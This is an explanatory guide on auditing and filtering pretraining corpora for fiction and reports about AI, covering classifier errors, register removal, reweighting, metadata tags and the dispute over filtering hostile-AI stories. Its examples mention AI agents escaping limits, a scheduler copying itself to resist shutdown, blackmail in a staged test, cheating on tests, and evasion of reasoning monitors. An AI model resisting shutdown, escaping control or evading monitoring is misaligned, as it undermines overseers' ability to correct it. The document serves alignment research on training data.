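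Recognising a description of space in a sentence is a narrower task than deciding whether a document is fiction. Piper and Zhou classified whole documents, and their results on GPT-4's stories depended heavily on the training data. An auditor could have several current models write news items, columns, forecasts and stories about the same AI events, then compare the classifier's errors on these texts with its errors on human texts about similar events. People should check the register of each text before the comparison.

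### Which errors matter

The same table of confusions can be acceptable for one purpose and useless for another.

| Purpose | Most harmful error | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Removing fiction from a training corpus | Real incidents labelled as fiction | Share of reports lost, for each kind of incident |
| Collecting stories to study | Reports and scenarios labelled as fiction | Precision for fiction |
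| Collecting facts about AI incidents | Stories labelled as reports | Precision for reports |
| Measuring how much fiction a corpus holds | More errors in one direction than the other | Share of fiction before and after the audit |

In the example, a developer who deleted everything labelled fiction would remove 400 of the 500 stories, along with 490 other documents. Those 490 would include 240 of the 6,000 reports, a loss that may seem small.

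Topic bias could make that loss much worse. Suppose 300 of the 6,000 reports describe agents that broke out of their limits, and 200 of the 240 mistakes fall on those reports. The filter would then delete two thirds of the collection's factual reports of such incidents, although the classifier's accuracy would still be 88.9%. A model trained on what remained might tell users that AI agents break out only in fiction.

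Besides setting a stricter threshold for fiction, the developer could use a large language model to recheck documents labelled fiction that come from news sites or carry a news agency's abbreviation. This would take much less compute than rechecking the whole corpus, and these documents are likely to include many of the real incidents.

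## Using the labels to describe or change a training corpus

Once an audit has shown how often the labels are wrong, a developer can use the labels to report what a corpus contains or to plan new documents to add. The developer can also use them to remove one kind of text, tag it, or change how much of it a model is trained on.

### Reporting the make-up of AI discourse

To describe a corpus, the developer finds the documents about AI, runs the classifier on them and uses the audit to correct the counts. In the example of 10,000 documents, the correction lowered the share of fiction from 8.9% to 5%.

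The report should count tokens as well as documents, because a model trains on every token and stories can be long. If stories averaged 4,000 tokens and other documents 800, stories would be 5% of the documents but a much larger share of the text:

(5 × 4,000) / (5 × 4,000 + 95 × 800) ≈ 0.21

The worst mistakes are likely to come before the classifier runs, when the developer decides which documents are about AI. For example, the keywords that most often triggered the blocklist of Tice and colleagues were technical terms such as "machine learning", so the share of text it flagged doesn't measure how much of the web is about menacing machines. The list would also probably miss the story about Marit's scheduler, which never uses a word like "AI" or "robot".

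### What removing a register costs

Deleting a register is easy once the labels exist, but the effect on a model's abilities is hard to predict. The most direct evidence comes from Myntti and colleagues, who trained separate models on single registers from the HPLT corpus and on mixtures of registers. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on up to 100 billion tokens. They tested all the models on nine standard benchmarks of science, general knowledge and common sense.

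| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mixture of instructions, descriptions and Opinion | 47.5% |
| The same mixture with Narrative added | 47.2% |
| The same mixture without Opinion | 46.6% |
| Unfiltered sample of the corpus | 45.7% |
| Opinion only | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions only | 44.7% |
| Narrative only | 44.1% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Song lyrics and poems only | 35.8% |

News did surprisingly badly. Opinion came fourth among the single-register models, practically level with instructions. Mixtures of strong registers did best.

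The averages hide large differences between tests. The Narrative model did well on questions about social situations but barely beat guessing on hard science questions. The model trained on instructions was among the best at physical reasoning and among the worst at general knowledge. Removing a register from the corpus may therefore make a model lose a particular ability even if its average score hardly changes.

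These results don't show how much removing fiction would hurt a model's performance. Narrative in this corpus is mostly news and blogs, and no model was trained on short stories alone. Training on one register also differs from leaving one out. The closest comparison is in the first two rows of the table, where leaving out Narrative raised the average by 0.3 points. With only one model for each dataset, a difference that small could be chance. None of the tests involved writing a story or acting as an assistant, and results from such small models cannot show how the same change would affect a much larger one.

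Removing text about AI may barely lower a model's scores on ordinary tests. Tice and colleagues' filtered model averaged 48% on seven ability tests, against 49% for the unfiltered one. None of these tests measured knowledge about AI, where the loss should be greatest. When the models were told they were AIs and asked personality questions, the filtered model's answers were closer to random and showed more manipulative and callous traits than the unfiltered model's. The team think the filtered model had a poor understanding of how an AI should behave.

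### Changing the proportions

A developer can also keep a register but change how much of it the model sees. Wettig and colleagues tested this with WebOrganizer's topic and format labels. They trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of categories and used the results to predict how well a model trained on any given mixture would do on a general knowledge test and a sentence completion test. They then searched for the best predicted mixture, increasing no category more than 6.5 times to avoid running out of documents.

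The new mixtures raised the average accuracy of billion-parameter models on nine tests from 51.6% to 53.4% with the best mixture of formats, and to 54.6% with topics and formats combined. Mixing also helped when a filter had already limited the corpus to educational pages, raising accuracy from 54.2% to 56.2%. Format labels can therefore be used to improve a corpus, although mixing automatic clusters worked almost as well, at 53.2%. The practical advantage of labels is that people can understand them, so a developer can ask for fewer short stories without first working out what each cluster contains.

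Reweighting a corpus to improve results on some tests can hurt abilities that those tests don't measure. The mixture of formats lowered accuracy on social questions from 49.9% to 47.4%, even though the average rose.

Label errors also weaken the effect. Suppose a developer wants to cut the 500 stories in the 10,000-document example to 100, and so keeps one in five documents labelled fiction. This leaves 180 stories: 80 of the 400 that the classifier labelled correctly and all 100 that it missed. The same step removes 192 of the 240 factual reports mislabelled as fiction.

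### Marking documents with tags

Tagging, which researchers call metadata conditioning, keeps every document and adds a tag before it to indicate what kind of text follows. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues used the name of the website as the tag. The model could use the tag to predict the document, but the training program scored only its predictions of the document. The team left the tags out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them.

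A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude from tests with scrambled addresses that the tags help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Users can also put a tag before a question. The model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the tag was the name of a trivia site, compared with 53.6% when it was the name of a forum known for offensive posts. The untagged phase is essential, because a model that saw only tagged documents scored 28.8% on hard science questions without a tag, against 42.7% for an ordinary model.

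Genre tags have had a different effect. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, put WebOrganizer's topic and format labels before 90% of the documents that they used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It learned no faster than an ordinary model, but the labels let the researchers steer what it wrote. For each possible next word, they compared the model's score with and without the tag, then exaggerated the difference:

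new score = score without tag + γ × (score with tag − score without tag)

The tag has no effect at γ = 0, its normal effect at 1, and a stronger effect above 1. GPT-4o rated the model's continuations of history prompts 5.35 out of 10 without a tag and 7.15 with a strengthened one. But steering can change facts as well as style. With the tags for fashion and personal blogs and γ set to 2, the model attributed Julius Caesar's assassination to "his taste in makeup".

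Finer labels speed up training. In *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a language model described each page's topic and format freely instead of choosing from WebOrganizer's lists. A model trained with these descriptions needed about 20% less text to match one trained without them. The method worked about as well when the description came after the document and the model had to predict it. A status label in that position might give a model practice at recognising fiction, though the four statuses are probably too coarse to speed up training.

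None of these experiments tested whether tags help a model distinguish invented events from real ones. The disclaimer experiments of Slocum and colleagues, in which models absorbed plausible claims despite a warning, give reason to doubt that they do. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study using artificial languages, also found that training with tags can make a model worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. This may be a problem for chatbots, because someone who asks whether a scheduling system has ever copied itself will usually type one untagged sentence.

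Wrong tags could also do more harm than no tags, for example if a classifier marks reports of escaped agents as Invented.

### Adding new documents

A developer can use the labels to find what a corpus lacks. If nearly every story about a shutdown ends with the machine resisting, the developer can have a language model write stories in which the machine cooperates. This is cheap. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens.

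Adding documents can also make a model somewhat less capable. The model given good examples throughout training averaged 45% on the ability tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model, and its score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. Adding the examples only in the later stages gave an average of 47%. Since each result comes from one training run, some of these differences may be random.

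The larger risk is that the new documents will mislead the model about the world. If a developer adds 10,000 made-up news items about obliging depot schedulers, the experiments with invented articles suggest that a model will learn the false claims in them. Openly fictional stories, like those Kutasov and colleagues used, do not present made-up events as news. Every added document should also carry its status label, so that nobody later counts it as evidence of how AI systems behave.

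### The dispute over filtering

Some people concerned with AI safety want developers to remove or reduce stories about hostile AI before training, along with much of the safety literature. They fear that models learn to misbehave from such texts, and they doubt that post-training fully undoes the effect. Models made fewer misaligned choices after Tice and colleagues filtered their training corpus, which supports this view, although the filter removed much more than stories.

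A related proposal is to have a language model rewrite hostile texts. In a rewritten depot story, the scheduler might begin to copy itself, think about what Marit would want, and stop. A model trained on this version would still learn what resistance to shutdown looks like. But rewriting the news item in the same way would make it false, so rewriting depends on reliable status labels even more than deletion does.

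Critics reply that adding good examples works better than filtering, and that filtering contributes little once those examples are present. Tice and colleagues tested the two together. With good examples throughout base training, filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 9% to 4%, but after post-training the rates were 9% without filtering and 7% with it. When the good examples came at the very end of base training, the filtered model did slightly worse after post-training, with a rate of 12% compared with 9% for the unfiltered model.

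Critics also argue that models need accurate accounts of AI failures. A model that has never read about an AI cheating on its tests may not recognise its own cheating if training rewards it, and would be little help to someone investigating the problem. Tice and colleagues point to research in which some exposure to toxic text led to safer models. They still see a use for filtering out some text, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model avoid detection. They suggest combining selective removal with good examples and added context for bad ones.

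The evidence favours adding good examples over removing bad ones, but some of the disagreement is about different kinds of text. The argument that models need to know about failures is strong for incident reports and research papers, but much weaker for thrillers. A developer with status labels could reduce the thrillers and keep the reports and papers. This would not satisfy people who also want safety essays removed, and nobody has shown that reducing fiction alone improves a model's behaviour.

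### What the labels change in a keyword filter

A blocklist doesn't allow this compromise. The one Tice and colleagues built would delete both a story about HAL 9000 and METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. They designed it for an experiment and say such rules are probably unsuitable for production.

The list could instead be used to find candidates for removal, and a classifier could select which of them to remove. The classifier would then have to process less than a tenth of the corpus.

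| Document | Blocklist alone | Blocklist, then removal of hostile fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction in which HAL 9000 kills a crew | Removed | Removed |
| METR's report on the break-in | Removed | Kept |
| Technical article about transformers | Removed | Kept |
| Encyclopedia entry on *2001: A Space Odyssey* | Removed | Depends on the policy for plot summaries |
| Story about Marit and the scheduler | Probably kept | Probably kept |

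The last row shows a limit of this design, since the classifier runs only on documents that the blocklist flagged. A developer can estimate how many documents the blocklist missed by running the classifier on a random sample of unflagged pages.

### A worked decision

Suppose a team wants less fiction about villainous AI in its corpus but wants to keep every report of a real incident. It needs the form and status labels, plus a Hostile label for texts in which an AI deceives, harms or resists people, because register labels alone can't identify a villain. The team decides to keep scenarios and plot summaries, because it only wants to reduce stories and wants the model to be able to discuss films.

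It then applies these rules in order:

1. Keep every document that scores at least 0.2 for Reported.
2. From the rest, select documents that score at least 0.8 for Invented and 0.7 for Hostile and have the form Narrative or Exchange.
3. Have a large language model read each selected document in full, with its web address and any notices, and put back any that might be a report.
4. Keep a random one in five of the documents still selected, and store the others outside the corpus.

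The thresholds are starting points for the team to adjust on its own labelled sample. They are deliberately uneven because the team would rather keep some fiction about villainous AI than lose reports of real incidents. The Brennick news item would get a middling score for both Reported and Invented, so the first rule would keep it. Leistner's article about blackmail in a staged test should also stay, since it is both Reported and Invented.

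With invented but plausible error rates, a collection of a million documents about AI might change as follows.

| | Villain stories | Incident reports | Other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 20,000 | 30,000 | 950,000 |
| Selected by the first two rules | 14,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Still selected after the second reading | 13,600 | 10 | 200 |
| Taken out of the corpus | 10,880 | 8 | 160 |

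The number of villain stories falls by more than half, to 9,120, and the team loses eight incident reports. It could keep those eight only by having people read every document still selected, which may be practical here but not for a much larger corpus.

The rules remove the most obvious fiction but keep stories that resemble reports, which a model is most likely to learn as fact. The team can reduce this problem by using fan-fiction tags and the names of fiction sites to find realistic stories, then reviewing them separately.

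Before training, the team should collect incident reports from newspapers and published investigations without using the classifier, then run all four rules on them. If it tests 3,000 reports and loses none, it can be about 95% confident that the true loss rate is below 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%, which would be at most 30 reports in this collection. The estimate holds only if the test reports resemble those in the corpus, so the test set should include forum posts and first-person accounts as well as agency news. People should also read a random sample of the removed stories to check that the AI in them is hostile.

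The last check is to train models on the corpus with and without the change, several times each if the budget allows. The team should compare how the models act when someone tries to shut them down, what they know about real incidents, how well they reason about social situations, and whether they can still write a convincing villain. If the models trained on less villain fiction behave no better, the team should put the stories back and focus on adding good examples.
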